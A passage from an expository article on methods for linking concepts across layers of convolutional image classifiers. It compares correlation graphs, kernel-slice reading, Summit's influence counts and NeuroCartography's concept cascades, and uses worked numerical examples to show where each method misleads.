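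A second test is more convincing evidence that the patterns are useful. Given three labelled examples of a bird's head, a system built on the graph located heads in new photographs with an average error of 0.0862, compared with 0.2333 for the next best of the main baselines. A version that used part labels to choose its patterns had an error of 0.0915, so the patterns chosen without labels were at least as good. The graph-based system did worse than another method on cows in the Pascal VOC Part photographs, with an error of 0.258 compared with 0.220.

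Both tests evaluate patterns rather than links. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the work, compares heat maps of the patterns with Grad-CAM, which highlights the areas that contribute most to a class score. Grad-CAM concentrates on the most distinctive parts of the animal, while the graph covers all of it fairly evenly. This is as expected, since the method finds parts that appear together, whether or not the classifier relies on them. Zhang and colleagues call the graph a rough representation of the network.

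### Graphs of correlated activations

More recent graphs often use plain correlation over many images. Songdechakraiwut and Wu (2024), in *Functional Connectomes of Neural Networks*, borrow the idea from brain imaging, where two regions can have correlated activity without a direct anatomical connection. They record each neuron's output for every image in a dataset and calculate the Pearson correlation $\rho_{jk}$ for each pair of neurons. This is 1 if the two outputs rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 if one falls as the other rises in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relation. The strength of the link is the absolute value, $|\rho_{jk}|$, so tracing concepts by link strength would not distinguish two neurons that are active on opposite sets of images from two that are always active together.

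Songdechakraiwut and Wu trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but built the graphs from only the 384 neurons in the two fully connected layers near the end. They made a separate graph for each class in each of 20 networks, then tested whether a clustering algorithm could group the 200 graphs by class from their shapes alone. The clusters' purity, the share of graphs that belonged to the most common class in their cluster, was between 0.50 and 0.54. They give 0.1 as the score for random clusters. A little over 0.2 is fairer, because the most common class in a random cluster of 20 graphs usually makes up more than a tenth of it, but the result is still well above that. The correlations between neurons therefore depend on the images, since a trained network's weights are the same whichever class it is processing.

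Two papers extend these graphs to convolutional layers. *Data-Efficient Neural Training with Dynamic Connectomes* (2025) correlates neurons' full activation maps, which is hard to do across layers when the maps differ in size. *Connectome-Guided Automatic Learning Rates for Deep Networks* (2025) reduces each neuron's response to one number per image, so a graph can include neurons from several layers. Both papers use the graphs to improve training rather than to trace concepts.

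*Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the same measure to models that process images and text, with a separate graph for each layer. *ConwayNet* (2026) compared two small classifiers of handwritten digits, one of them with lateral inhibition, in which active units suppress others. Each unit in the network with lateral inhibition had a correlation above 0.5 with about 28 other units, compared with about 3 in the plain network. A layout drawn from the links alone recovered much of the image's spatial arrangement, so those correlations largely reflect where in the image the units respond.

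### Why co-activation doesn't show cause

Suppose someone runs 1,000 photographs through a classifier and counts how often a "road" neuron and a "wheel" neuron are active. The numbers here are invented:

| Photographs | Both active | Only "road" | Only "wheel" | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 street scenes | 128 | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| 800 others | 2 | 38 | 38 | 722 |
| All 1,000 | 130 | 70 | 70 | 730 |

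Across all the photographs, "wheel" is active in 65% of those where "road" is active and in only 9% of the rest. The correlation is 0.56, enough for a strong link in any of these graphs. But "wheel" is active in 80% of street scenes and 5% of other photographs, whether or not "road" is active. The whole correlation arises because street scenes tend to contain both roads and wheels. Splitting the photographs by content shows this here, but for a real pair of neurons, nobody knows in advance which split to make.

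The counts don't show direction either. Swapping the names "road" and "wheel" leaves the table unchanged. If "road" is in mixed4b and "wheel" is in mixed4c, which comes later, "wheel" can't affect "road", but we know that from the network's design. The counts still don't show whether "road" affects "wheel" at all.

If one concept is active more often than another, the difference can give their link a direction, but that doesn't necessarily mean one feeds the other. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) study graphs whose arrows run from general to specific concepts. One of their measures is the probability that the general concept is active when the specific one is. Every image that activates "tennis racket" should also activate "tennis", but many images of tennis show no racket. By this measure, "dog face" would point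 to "furry dog face" because every furry dog face is a dog face, even if no weights connected the two. Grandien and colleagues also found that a specific concept often suppresses the more general one, so closely related concepts can be active together less often than expected.

Two neurons can be active together even when one reduces the other's activation. Suppose a "car" neuron in mixed4c has a weight of 1 from a "tyre" neuron in mixed4b, a weight of −0.3 from a "road" neuron there, and no bias. In a typical street scene, "tyre" has an activation of 2 and "road" has an activation of 1, so the "car" neuron's activation is 2 − 0.3 = 1.7. In a photograph with neither, it is 0. Over many photographs, "road" and "car" will be strongly correlated, yet setting "road" to zero in the street scene would raise "car" from 1.7 to 2. Counting the images that activate both neurons would not reveal the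 negative weight, which is in the kernel slice between them.

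## Linking concepts by weights

To interpret a kernel slice, a researcher first has to know what the neurons at both ends respond to. In the slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore puts understanding the neurons before understanding the weights. If either neuron is mislabeled, the interpretation of the link will be wrong too. Polysemantic neurons make the task even harder. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons each have five unrelated meanings, the connection between them amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

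### What a kernel slice shows

A positive weight excites the later neuron (raises its total), and a negative weight inhibits it (lowers its total). The layout of the weights shows where the earlier concept has to be. Suppose a "car" neuron has no bias and these two slices, with invented numbers:

$$w_{\text{window}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}\qquad w_{\text{wheel}}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

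In a photograph of a car, the "window" neuron has an activation of 2 at both upper positions, and the "wheel" neuron has an activation of 3 at both lower positions. The windows contribute 4 and the wheels 6, so the "car" neuron's activation is 10. If the windows were below the wheels, the contributions would be −4 and −6, and ReLU would output 0. In a photograph of an office block covered in windows, the "window" neuron has an activation of 2 at all four positions and contributes 2 + 2 − 2 − 2 = 0.

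The office block shows why reducing a slice to one number is risky. The weights in the window slice add up to 0, so a graph based on their sum would have no edge from "window" to "car". Taking the square root of the sum of their squares gives 2, which keeps the edge but loses the signs and the layout. The wheel slice would also give 2, although its layout is the opposite.

### Curves, dog heads and a car

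The best-studied slices in InceptionV1 lead into the ten curve detectors of mixed3b. These neurons get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before, which depend on edge detectors. Olah and colleagues describe the slice between an early curve detector and a mixed3b detector of the same orientation as a 5-by-5 grid, with large positive weights along a curve and small negative or zero weights around them. The mixed3b neuron detects a long curve by adding up the evidence for short curves at each point along it.

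If the early detector responds to curves of the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative. If the two orientations differ only slightly, the positive weights are larger on the side where the two curves line up better. The pattern also rotates with the orientation of the mixed3b neuron. This regularity makes it unlikely that someone has read a curve into a noisy grid. It also saves a lot of work, because anyone who understands one detector's slices can largely predict those of the other detectors.

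The curve circuit has about 50,000 weights. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) compared the trained curve detectors with a version whose weights they had set by hand. The handmade neurons responded to synthetic curves in approximately the same way as the trained ones, across a range of radii and orientations. This is strong evidence that combining lines and short curves as the handmade version does is enough to detect curves. The trained neurons may do more than this, since the handmade version is less robust to changes in colour and texture, and Olah and colleagues say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

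Layout matters in the dog-head circuit too. Some neurons respond to a head together with a neck, and their slices have positive weights for the head only on the side where it should be. Later neurons combine the pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. The excitatory region in their slices extends from the centre in a different direction for each kind of head, so the snouts line up at the same point. Olah and colleagues find this striking because the network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. They argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited. They left that test of the dog-head circuit to a later article.

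The car detector that responds to windows above wheels is in mixed4c. *Zoom In An Introduction to Circuits*, a set of online notes on Olah and colleagues' article, also lists the car's body among the inputs. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) studied the same kind of neuron by taking the weights from all the input neurons at each kernel position and generating an image that matched the combination. The resulting grid shows window features above wheel features. This method doesn't require choosing the "window" and "wheel" neurons in advance, so it is a useful check on the hand-picked slices. However, it uses the same weights, and nobody seems to have rebuilt the car detector by hand as Cammarata and colleagues did with curves.

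Olah and colleagues found that the layer after the car detector has no dedicated car detector and spreads the concept over several neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors. They call this superposition, and suspect that it saves neurons while causing little confusion, because cars and dogs rarely appear together. Anyone who follows the large weights out of the car detector and relies on the neurons' labels will therefore wrongly conclude that the network uses cars as evidence for dogs.

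All of these accounts concentrate on the largest weights. Voss and colleagues warn that there is usually a long tail of small weights, and say they don't know how much it matters. It could matter a lot, since 500 contributions of 0.02 add as much to a neuron's total as ten contributions of 1. Automatic methods can at least make the choice of weights less arbitrary. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) presents one that removes connections while trying to preserve a chosen feature. It can find a separate, smaller circuit for each image, and it split a circle detector's circuit into an excitatory and an inhibitory part.

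### Summit's influence measure

Reading slices by hand takes too long for a whole network. In *Summit*, Hohman, Park and colleagues automated the search for important connections by combining the weights with activations from real photographs.

For one image, they convolve the source neuron's activation map with the slice that connects it to the target neuron. This gives a grid of contributions, the same numbers that the network adds up when it computes the target's activation map. They take the highest number in the grid as the source's influence on the target:

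$$L_{ij}=\max_p\sum_d w_{ij}(d)\,a_i(p+d)$$

In the worked convolution near the start, neuron A contributed 5 at one position and 3 at the next, so its influence is the larger value, 5. Neuron B contributed −3 and −4, so its influence is −3. Hohman and colleagues used the maximum because they reasoned that how strongly a feature appears matters more for classification than how many places in the image have it, which is what adding up the grid would measure for a dog ear or a wheel.

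They then combine the results for all images of a class by counting. For each target neuron and each image, they rank all the sources by influence and add one to the count for each of the top five. A connection's final count is the number of images in which its source ranked in the top five. The table shows an example for a "car" neuron with invented influence values, using four photographs, four sources and a top two instead of a top five.

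| Source | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Count | Average influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Window | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| Road | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Grass | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Road" is in the top two for photo 3, where the windows are hard to see, and for photo 4, where the wheels are hard to see. Its count is therefore 2, two-thirds of the count for "wheel", although its average influence is less than a third of that for "wheel". Counting prevents one photo with an extreme value from dominating the result, but it ignores the difference between a source that barely makes the top two and one that is far ahead.

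Suppose "grass" has only negative weights into "car" and lowers the total by 6 wherever there is a lawn. As long as each photograph has some area without grass, the highest contribution is 0. The measure therefore gives the same result for a strong inhibitor as for a neuron with no connection. The opposing pathways for left-facing and right-facing dog heads would lose their negative links in a graph built from this measure.

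The maximum contributions may also come from different places in the picture. "Wheel" may have its highest contribution at the bottom left and "window" at the top right, where the target neuron isn't active. The target's five strongest sources receive a point for every image, even if the total never rises above zero and the target isn't active anywhere.

### Summit's attribution graph

Hohman and colleagues use the counts as edge weights in a graph of the nine main layers. Adjacent layers have about 3.1 million pairs of neurons between them, and the graph has a few hundred thousand edges, which is too many to look at. To choose which neurons to keep, they also count how often each neuron is among the most active in its layer for the class. They then run Personalized PageRank, a version of an algorithm for ranking web pages, on both sets of counts. It gives a neuron a high score if it has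 strong edges to other high-scoring neurons, and it raises the scores of neurons that are often highly active. In each layer, they keep the highest-scoring neurons until these account for 7.5% of the layer's total score. These neurons and the edges between them form the class's attribution graph.

The early part of the graph for tench, a yellow-brown fish, has neurons for fingers, hands and people. The first detectors for fish and scales appear in mixed4d, and none of them responds to a fish's eye, face or fins. The graph has these features because most training photographs of tench show a person holding one up. Lionfish have venomous spines, so people don't normally hold them, and their graph has no people detectors. It has detectors for stripes and quills that lead to one for orange fish in water.

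These edges are better evidence than a correlation between "hand" and "tench" would be, because they come from contributions that the network actually added up. But a source can be among the five largest contributors without being necessary, so the tench detectors might be just as active without the hand neurons. Hohman and colleagues checked their interpretation against the photographs and the lionfish graph, but did not report removing the hand neurons to see whether the score for tench fell.

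### Links between groups

NeuroCartography starts from nearly the same counts but draws edges between neuron groups. For groups $G_1$ and $G_2$ in successive layers, Park and colleagues take the average count over every pair with one neuron from each group:

$$W(G_1,G_2)=\frac{1}{|G_1|\,|G_2|}\sum_{i\in G_1}\sum_{j\in G_2}I_{ij}$$

$I_{ij}$ is the number of the class's images in which the connection from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ was a main route.

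Suppose each group has ten neurons and the class has 1,300 images. If one of the 100 pairs has a count of 1,000 and the other 99 each have a count of 20, the average is (1,000 + 99 × 20)/100 = 29.8. If all 100 pairs had a count of 30, the average would be 30, and the two edges would look equally thick. But in the first case one connection is a main route for most of the class, while in the second each connection is a main route for only about 2.3% of it.

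The average also puts large groups at a disadvantage. If only five sources can gain a point for each target and image, as in Summit, 1,300 images yield 6,500 points per target. A group of one neuron can average at most 1,300, one point per image. A group of ten can get all 6,500 points, but its average is then only 650, and for a group of 50 the limit is 130. Neurons are grouped because some are duplicates, yet each duplicate beyond the fifth lowers the maximum strength of the group's links.

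Ten duplicate neurons that contribute 1 each have the same effect on a later neuron as one neuron that contributes 10. A measure that better reflects this would add up the whole source group's contribution at each position, take the highest total for each target neuron, and then average over the targets. A simpler improvement would be to show the largest count next to the average, which would reveal the one strong connection in the example.

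The average also hides opposing effects within a group. If one "dog face" neuron excites a later neuron and another inhibits it, the edge represents only the excitation.

### Why the size of a weight can mislead

Comparing raw weights has a further problem, which has nothing to do with photographs or groups. For any positive number $c$, ReLU satisfies

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,x)=c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

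Multiplying all of a neuron's incoming weights and its bias by $c$ therefore multiplies its activation by $c$ everywhere. Dividing all its outgoing weights by $c$ then cancels the change, because each contribution to the next layer is

$$\frac{w_{ij}}{c}\cdot c\,a_i=w_{ij}\,a_i$$

Every later activation and every class score stays exactly the same. Max-pooling doesn't change this, since multiplying all the values in a window by $c$ also multiplies their maximum by $c$.

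The earlier "car" neuron has weights of 1 from "tyre" and −0.3 from "road". Rescaling "tyre" with $c=10$ raises its activation from 2 to 20 and lowers its weight into "car" to 0.1. Its contribution is still 2 and the activation of "car" is still 1.7, but ranking the inputs by the size of their weights now puts "road" ahead of "tyre". The original and rescaled networks give the same output for every photograph, so what the network computes doesn't determine the ranking.

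Training doesn't usually leave neurons on very different scales, partly because many training procedures penalise large weights, but it doesn't put them all on one scale either. Rescaling neurons doesn't change the layout or signs within a single slice, because it multiplies the whole slice by the same positive number. This is one reason to trust the curve slices more than a list of the network's largest weights.

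Summit's influence measure mostly avoids the problem of arbitrary neuron scales. Rescaling a source neuron multiplies its activation by some number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number, so its influence stays the same. Rescaling the target neuron multiplies the influence of all its sources by the same number, so its five most influential sources don't change.

The choice of which neurons to display is more sensitive to each neuron's scale. Park and colleagues count a neuron as important for a class if it is often among the five most active in its layer, so rescaling a neuron can put it on that list or take it off. Hohman and colleagues describe a similar ranking for each image in words, but their formula instead divides by a neuron's total over all images, which would cancel the scale. They found five neurons that had high activations regardless of the class, including mixed3a-67,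 which responds to the frame of the image. They excluded all five and generated every graph again. Dividing each neuron's activation by its own typical maximum would remove the effect of scale, though a neuron that responds to the frame of every image might still need to be excluded.

### Weights across several layers

Tracing a concept from mixed3b to mixed4e means crossing several layers, and it is tempting to multiply the weights along the way. If neuron $i$ feeds several neurons $j$, and these feed neuron $k$, the combined weight (leaving out positions) is

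$$E_{ik}=\sum_j w_{ij}\,w_{jk}$$

These products, which Voss and colleagues call expanded weights, can reveal a simple pattern that isn't obvious in any one layer. For example, neuron mixed3b-208 responds to a black-and-white centre. It combines several neurons that respond to the absence of colour, and the expanded weights one layer further back show that together these neurons detect a lack of colour in the middle.

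The formula treats every ReLU between $i$ and $k$ as if it passed its input through unchanged. In a real image, a ReLU is open where its input is positive and closed elsewhere, and a closed one blocks the route. The correct weight for small changes at one position in one image is

$$E_{ik}(\mathbf{x})=\sum_j w_{ij}\,g_j(\mathbf{x})\,w_{jk}$$

where $g_j(\mathbf{x})$ is 1 if neuron $j$'s ReLU is open for image $\mathbf{x}$ and 0 if it is closed. A product that runs through a curve detector, for instance, describes a route that is closed at the 90% of positions where, according to *Curve Detectors*, the neuron is inactive.

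Voss and colleagues give a case where the product is badly wrong. Neuron mixed3b-345 detects boundaries between objects, partly by combining neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other. It doesn't matter which side has the detail. A minimal version has a fine-detail neuron with activation $l$ on the left and $r$ on the right:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(l-r),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(r-l),\qquad \text{boundary}=h_1+h_2$$

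The expanded weight from the left side is 1 × 1 through $h_1$ plus −1 × 1 through $h_2$, which is 0. The expanded weight from the right side is also 0. These weights imply that fine detail has no effect on the boundary neuron. But if $l=3$ and $r=0$, the boundary neuron's activation is 3, and all of it comes from fine detail. For this image $h_1$ is active and $h_2$ is inactive, so the correct weights are 1 for the left side and −1 for the right. If the detail is on the right side instead, the signs swap.

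Voss and colleagues suggest calculating the gradient for a particular image, taking into account which ReLUs are active, or finding the largest gradient that any image could produce. Attribution methods such as integrated gradients build on the same idea. The link then depends on the image, so a researcher who wants one arrow from "fine detail" to "boundary" has to decide how to combine images in which the effect has opposite signs.

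Even a link between adjacent main layers of InceptionV1 can involve a product of weights, because 1×1 convolutions form a bottleneck before the larger kernels. A 1×1 slice is a single weight with a sign but no spatial layout, so it can only connect concepts at the same position. Voss and colleagues find that bottleneck neurons are often polysemantic, which is one reason to skip them by multiplying the weights on either side.

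Suppose a bottleneck neuron receives 2 from "window" and −3 from "fur", and has a weight of 4 into "car". Multiplying 2 by 4 gives "window" a contribution of 8 to "car". But the bottleneck's total input is −1, so its ReLU outputs 0 and "car" receives nothing. Without the input from "fur", "car" would receive the full 8. The 5-by-5 slice of weights from "window" to "car" describes what happens when the other inputs leave the bottleneck's total positive.

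For these two-step routes, Hohman and colleagues take the smaller of the two counts. This avoids multiplying weights, but the counts may come from different images. In a class of 1,200 images, the first step could be a main route for 600 images and the second step for the other 600.

The pooling branch of each module, where a 1×1 convolution follows max-pooling, needs a different adjustment. Drawing the single weight as a 3×3 grid of equal weights shows the right area, but only the highest of the nine values in that area has any effect.

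Residual networks such as ResNet-50 add skip connections, which carry a block's input past its convolutions and add it to their output. For most blocks, this links each neuron directly to the same-numbered neuron one block later, with a fixed weight of 1. No kernel contains this link, so a tool that reads only kernel slices will miss it. Hohman and colleagues propose adding skip connections to the graph as extra edges. This would record the links, but the number of routes grows quickly because a signal can go through or around each block's convolutions. ResNet-50's 16 blocks give 2¹⁶ (65,536) routes, before counting the choice of neurons inside each block.

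## Activating a neuron group without an image and following the effect

One can set a neuron group's activations by hand and run the later layers on them, instead of multiplying weights along each route. Every ReLU then works as usual, and the result includes every route without the need to list them. NeuroCartography's concept cascade mode does this without an input image.

### How the concept cascade mode works

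The user starts from the graph for one class, such as Maltese dog, switches to cascade mode and clicks on a neuron group. Park and colleagues' system then sets every value in the activation maps of the group's neurons to 1 and feeds these maps forward to the later layers through the network's existing connections. For a group of two neurons in mixed4c, where each map has 14 by 14 positions, the system sets 392 values to 1.

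The system displays triggered groups that contribute strongly to the class on the left, within the class's own graph, and other triggered groups on the right. For Maltese dog, those on the right include "bear face" and "black dog face", which are related to the class but less important for predicting it. The edges in the class graph come from photographs of one class and connect only successive layers. The cascade has neither restriction, so it can show how a concept affects others several layers later and in other classes.

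Park and colleagues don't specify what happens to the other neurons in the group's layer. Since there is no image to activate them, they are probably all at 0, but the system could also give them the values they have for a blank image. They also don't specify whether later neurons keep their biases, or how strongly a group must respond before the system displays it. Some cutoff is necessary, because the clicked group has weights into many later neurons and will activate many of them slightly. The calculations below assume that the other neurons in the clicked group's layer are at 0.

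### The dog-face and curve cascades

Park and colleagues found a "dog face" group in mixed4c, which includes neuron 460, while examining the Maltese dog class. When they activated it, the cascade ran through mixed4d to mixed4e and reached a "furry dog face" group, along with groups for black or brown dogs with a white nose or white fur. Their diagram lists Maltese dog, toy poodle, beagle, Appenzeller and "other animals". They call a route that related classes share a backbone concept pathway.

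The cascade is weak evidence that "dog face" in particular leads to these later concepts, though it's plausible that several breeds share a dog-face detector. ImageNet has so many breeds that the later layers probably have plenty of dog detectors, and activating a random set of mixed4c neurons might trigger some of them too. Repeating the cascade with random groups of the same size would show how many dog concepts to expect by chance. Park and colleagues don't report doing this, and they give only examples of cascades, with no quantitative test.

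One neuron in the diagram, mixed4e-734, also shows how loose the labels can be. In another of the paper's examples it belongs to a "dog face" group, but on the map of neurons it is some distance from the rest of that group, and its neighbours respond to "furry body" and "furry head". This adds to the doubt about whether the route follows faces or just fur.

The other published cascade starts from a group in mixed3b_5x5 that detects curves of one orientation. Activating this group also activated curve detectors in mixed4a and its 3×3 and 5×5 branches. This example is easier to check than the dog example because other researchers had already identified curve detectors by hand. Park and colleagues show only the curve detectors that the cascade activated and don't report how many other neurons it activated, so the example doesn't establish how selective the cascade is.

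### What a map of ones can reveal

A map of ones has the same value everywhere, and the effect of this on later layers follows from the convolution formula. The derivation below is not a published finding.

Let $G$ be the activated group. Away from the borders of the map, the network multiplies every weight in a kernel slice by 1, so a neuron $j$ in the next layer has the activation

$$c_j=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_j+\sum_{i\in G}S_{ij}\Big),\qquad S_{ij}=\sum_d w_{ij}(d)$$

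All that neuron $j$ receives from each slice is the sum of its weights, $S_{ij}$. Its activation is also the same at every position, so the layer after that again receives constant maps:

$$c_k=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b_k+\sum_j S_{jk}\,c_j\Big)$$

Max-pooling doesn't change a constant map's value, so away from the borders, each kernel slice acts as a single number in the cascade. Randomly shuffling the weights within every slice would probably ruin the network's ability to recognise dogs, but it would leave this part of the cascade unchanged.

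Suppose a "fur" neuron feeds two neurons in the next layer through these slices, and all biases are 0:

$$w_{\text{patch}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1\\0.1&0.1&0.1\end{pmatrix}\qquad w_{\text{edge}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&-0.5\\0.5&0&-0.5\\0.5&0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The "fur patch" neuron responds to fur anywhere in its 3-by-3 area, while the "fur edge" neuron responds where there is fur on the left but not on the right. If "fur" is 1 everywhere, "fur patch" has an activation of 9 × 0.1 = 0.9. "Fur edge" receives 1.5 from its left column and −1.5 from its right column, so its activation is 0.

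In the next layer, a "large furry area" neuron takes its input from "fur patch", and an "animal outline" neuron takes its input from "fur edge". Each has a slice of nine weights of 0.1. "Large furry area" has an activation of 9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.81, and "animal outline" has an activation of 0.

Now suppose a photograph produces a "fur" activation of 1 in the left half of the map and 0 in the right half. "Fur edge" then has an activation of 1.5 in the two columns next to the boundary. Where the slice of "animal outline" covers both columns, it contains six of these values, which gives 6 × 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.9. The table shows each neuron's highest activation away from the borders.

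| Neuron | "Fur" is 1 everywhere | "Fur" is 1 in the left half |
|---|---|---|
| Fur patch | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Fur edge | 0 | 1.5 |
| Large furry area | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Animal outline | 0 | 0.9 |

The photograph activates "animal outline" more strongly than "large furry area", but the cascade would show only "large furry area". It also would not show the boundary detector that Voss and colleagues described, because that detector compares two sides, and a map of ones makes them equal.

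The sum of a slice's weights can also have the wrong sign. If a neuron responds to small spots, its slice might have 2 in the middle and −0.3 at the eight positions around it. One small spot contributes 2, but the weights add up to −0.4, so a map of ones would make the source look like an inhibitor.

Constant maps work much better when the layout of a slice matters less, and a 1×1 slice has no layout. In the curve circuits that were read by hand, positive weights dominate the slices between detectors of the same orientation. If the slices into mixed4a are similar, a map of ones would pick out roughly the right detectors, which may be why the curve example worked.

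Padding at the map's borders can distort the result. A kernel at the edge of the map extends past it, and networks usually fill the missing positions with zeros. At the right-hand border, the negative column of "fur edge" covers only these zeros, so the neuron's activation is 1.5, as if the fur ended there. If the system ranked neurons by the highest value in their maps, the measure Park and colleagues use to choose top images, "fur edge" would rank above "fur patch". The cascade would then include "fur edge" only because of the padding.

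Starting from mixed4c, the 5×5 kernels carry these border effects two positions further inwards with each module, so in mixed4e only the central 6-by-6 block of the 14-by-14 map is free of them. The next pooling layer reduces this block to 2 by 2, which is too small for even a 3×3 kernel to avoid the affected area. The formula with summed slices therefore describes one or two modules fairly well, which is about as far as the dog-face cascade goes, but it isn't reliable beyond that.

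### Missing inputs, biases and the value 1

Setting the rest of the layer to 0 removes all the inhibition those neurons would normally supply. Suppose a "bear face" neuron has a weight of 0.6 from "dog face", a weight of −0.8 from "floppy ear" and no bias. In a photograph of a dog that sets both inputs to 1, the total is −0.2 and the "bear face" neuron is inactive. In a cascade from "dog face" alone, its activation is 0.6. The published example does not show whether the "bear face" group appears in the Maltese dog cascade because bears and dogs have similar faces or because nothing was active that would normally rule out a bear.

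The cascade also lacks other neurons that would normally contribute to the effect. Suppose a "dog with collar" neuron has a weight of 1 from both "dog face" and "collar", and a bias of −1.5. It needs both inputs, so it stays inactive when only "dog face" is at 1. If the system ignores biases, "dog face" alone raises it to 1, and the cascade would make a dog's face appear sufficient to detect a collar.

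Keeping the biases causes a different problem. A neuron with a bias of 0.5 and no connection to the group would have an activation of 0.5, so it would appear to respond to the group. An easy fix is to run the network again with the group at 0 and subtract the resulting activations, which removes anything the biases produce on their own.

Keeping the biases also makes the choice of 1 matter more. Without biases, setting the group to 5 instead of 1 would multiply every later activation by 5 and leave their ranking unchanged, because both ReLU and max-pooling scale with their input. With biases, the level can determine whether a later neuron is active at all. For example, the collar neuron stays at 0 when "dog face" is set to 1 but rises to 0.5 when "dog face" is set to 2.

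Giving every neuron in the group the same value is arbitrary in either case. If one neuron usually reaches 10 on photographs of dogs and another usually reaches 1, setting both to 1 activates the first at a tenth of its usual strength and the second at full strength. Setting each neuron to its own typical maximum would avoid this imbalance.

A more basic worry is that the later layers' response may have little to do with how they process photographs. No photograph puts a dog's face at all 196 positions of a mixed4c map while leaving nearly every other neuron inactive, so training never exposed the later layers to anything like this. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that artificial changes to a network's activations often push them outside their natural range. This was true of a wide variety of methods, including some that alter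 the activations much less than setting a whole map to 1.

Such a state can even activate a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reviews work by Makelov and colleagues showing that an intervention can have the expected effect through a dormant parallel pathway, and notes that Wu and colleagues dispute how common this is. For the dog-face cascade, one could check for dormant pathways by seeing whether the neurons along the route are also active together on photographs of dogs.

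### A more realistic stimulus

The simplest improvement is to activate the group in a small area of the map. If "fur" is 1 at a single position and 0 elsewhere, the "fur edge" neuron activates to 0.5 at three positions, and "fur patch" to 0.1 at nine. A 3-by-3 block of ones raises the highest activations to 1.5 and 0.9. Either stimulus would reveal the edge detector that a full map of ones misses. For "dog face", the block should be about as large as the area that the group's neurons respond to in photographs.

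Researchers have already used stimuli of this kind in generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images instead of classifying them. *GAN Dissection* (2018) forces chosen neurons on or off at chosen locations and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. Its stimulus level is also less arbitrary because, according to *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022), the method sets the neurons to a constant specific to the object class. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) selected the 20 neurons most specific to doors in a network that generates outdoor church scenes, to add doors by forcing those neurons on.

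*On the Units of GANs (Extended Abstract)* (2019) also measures the effects of activating neurons, which NeuroCartography's cascades do not. It defines an average causal effect, which compares how much of an object appears in the generated images when the neurons are on and when they are off. This is possible because a GAN outputs an image, and anyone can see whether it contains a door. In a classifier, the result is a change in some later neuron, and interpreting that change depends on the later neuron's label being right.

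Neuroscientists also stimulate neurons while the brain is processing real input. *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks* (2019) describes an experiment in which monkeys looked at noisy images and judged whether each showed a face. When researchers electrically stimulated clusters of face-selective neurons, the monkeys chose "face" more often. The paper also reports a similar test on a classifier of handwritten digits. Changing the biases of whole layers had an inconsistent effect on the convolutional layers, which the paper suggests may be because all the digits share the first layer's features. Changing a neuron's bias also shifts its input by the same amount at every position, so this stimulus has much the same weakness as a map of ones.

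*Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) simulates an electrode more closely. The change in activity fades with distance from the electrode, and a stronger current spreads further. The distances are in millimetres of simulated brain tissue, so a version for InceptionV1 would have to use positions in the activation map instead.

Another approach is to optimise an image to activate the group, as researchers do for single neurons. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), a survey, notes that DeepDream pictures come from doing this for all the neurons in a layer at once, so it should work for a group too. All the other neurons would then have values that an image can produce. But an image optimised for "dog face" would probably also have fur and ears, which could activate "furry dog face" even if the group had no effect on it.

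It would be better to combine a real background with a real pattern of activations. One could take a photograph of a dog whose face is out of view and record the activations in mixed4c. One would then replace the group's values in a small area with values recorded from a visible dog face, and run the later layers with and without the replacement. For a later neuron $k$, the effect at position $p$ is

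$$\Delta_k(p)=a_k(p\mid\text{face pattern inserted})-a_k(p\mid\text{original photograph})$$

Averaging this difference over many photographs would give the cascade. The subtraction removes whatever the biases or the background produce on their own. The other neurons can still inhibit or help, and the pattern has the shape and strength of a real response. Photographs of dogs make better backgrounds than photographs of beaches, because they already contain the fur and legs that normally go with a dog's face. Some combinations would still be unnatural, since the group would respond to a face while the neurons around it responded to whatever was actually in that spot.

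Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* also mentions causal scrubbing, which resamples activations from real inputs, likewise to keep the network within its usual range. *Granular Concept Circuits* (2025) avoids artificial stimuli from the start by building its circuits around a query image.

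## Tracing a concept forward from a real image

A photograph of a scoreboard may also show flags, a clock and some sky. *Granular Concept Circuits*, by Kwon, Lee and Choi, traces each of these concepts separately through the network, starting from the activations that the photograph produces. The rest of the layer can therefore help or inhibit as it normally does, unlike in NeuroCartography's cascade mode. However, the links apply only to that photograph (the query image), or to a few photographs that the user combines.

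The result for each concept is a circuit. It starts at one neuron, the root, and links neurons in successive layers.

### Choosing the roots

The roots are neurons that respond unusually strongly to the query image. Kwon and colleagues compare each neuron's activation for the query with its activations for the other images in the dataset, and use it as a root if the query ranks in the top 1%. This compares a neuron only with itself, so it doesn't matter whether its activations are usually near 1 or near 100.

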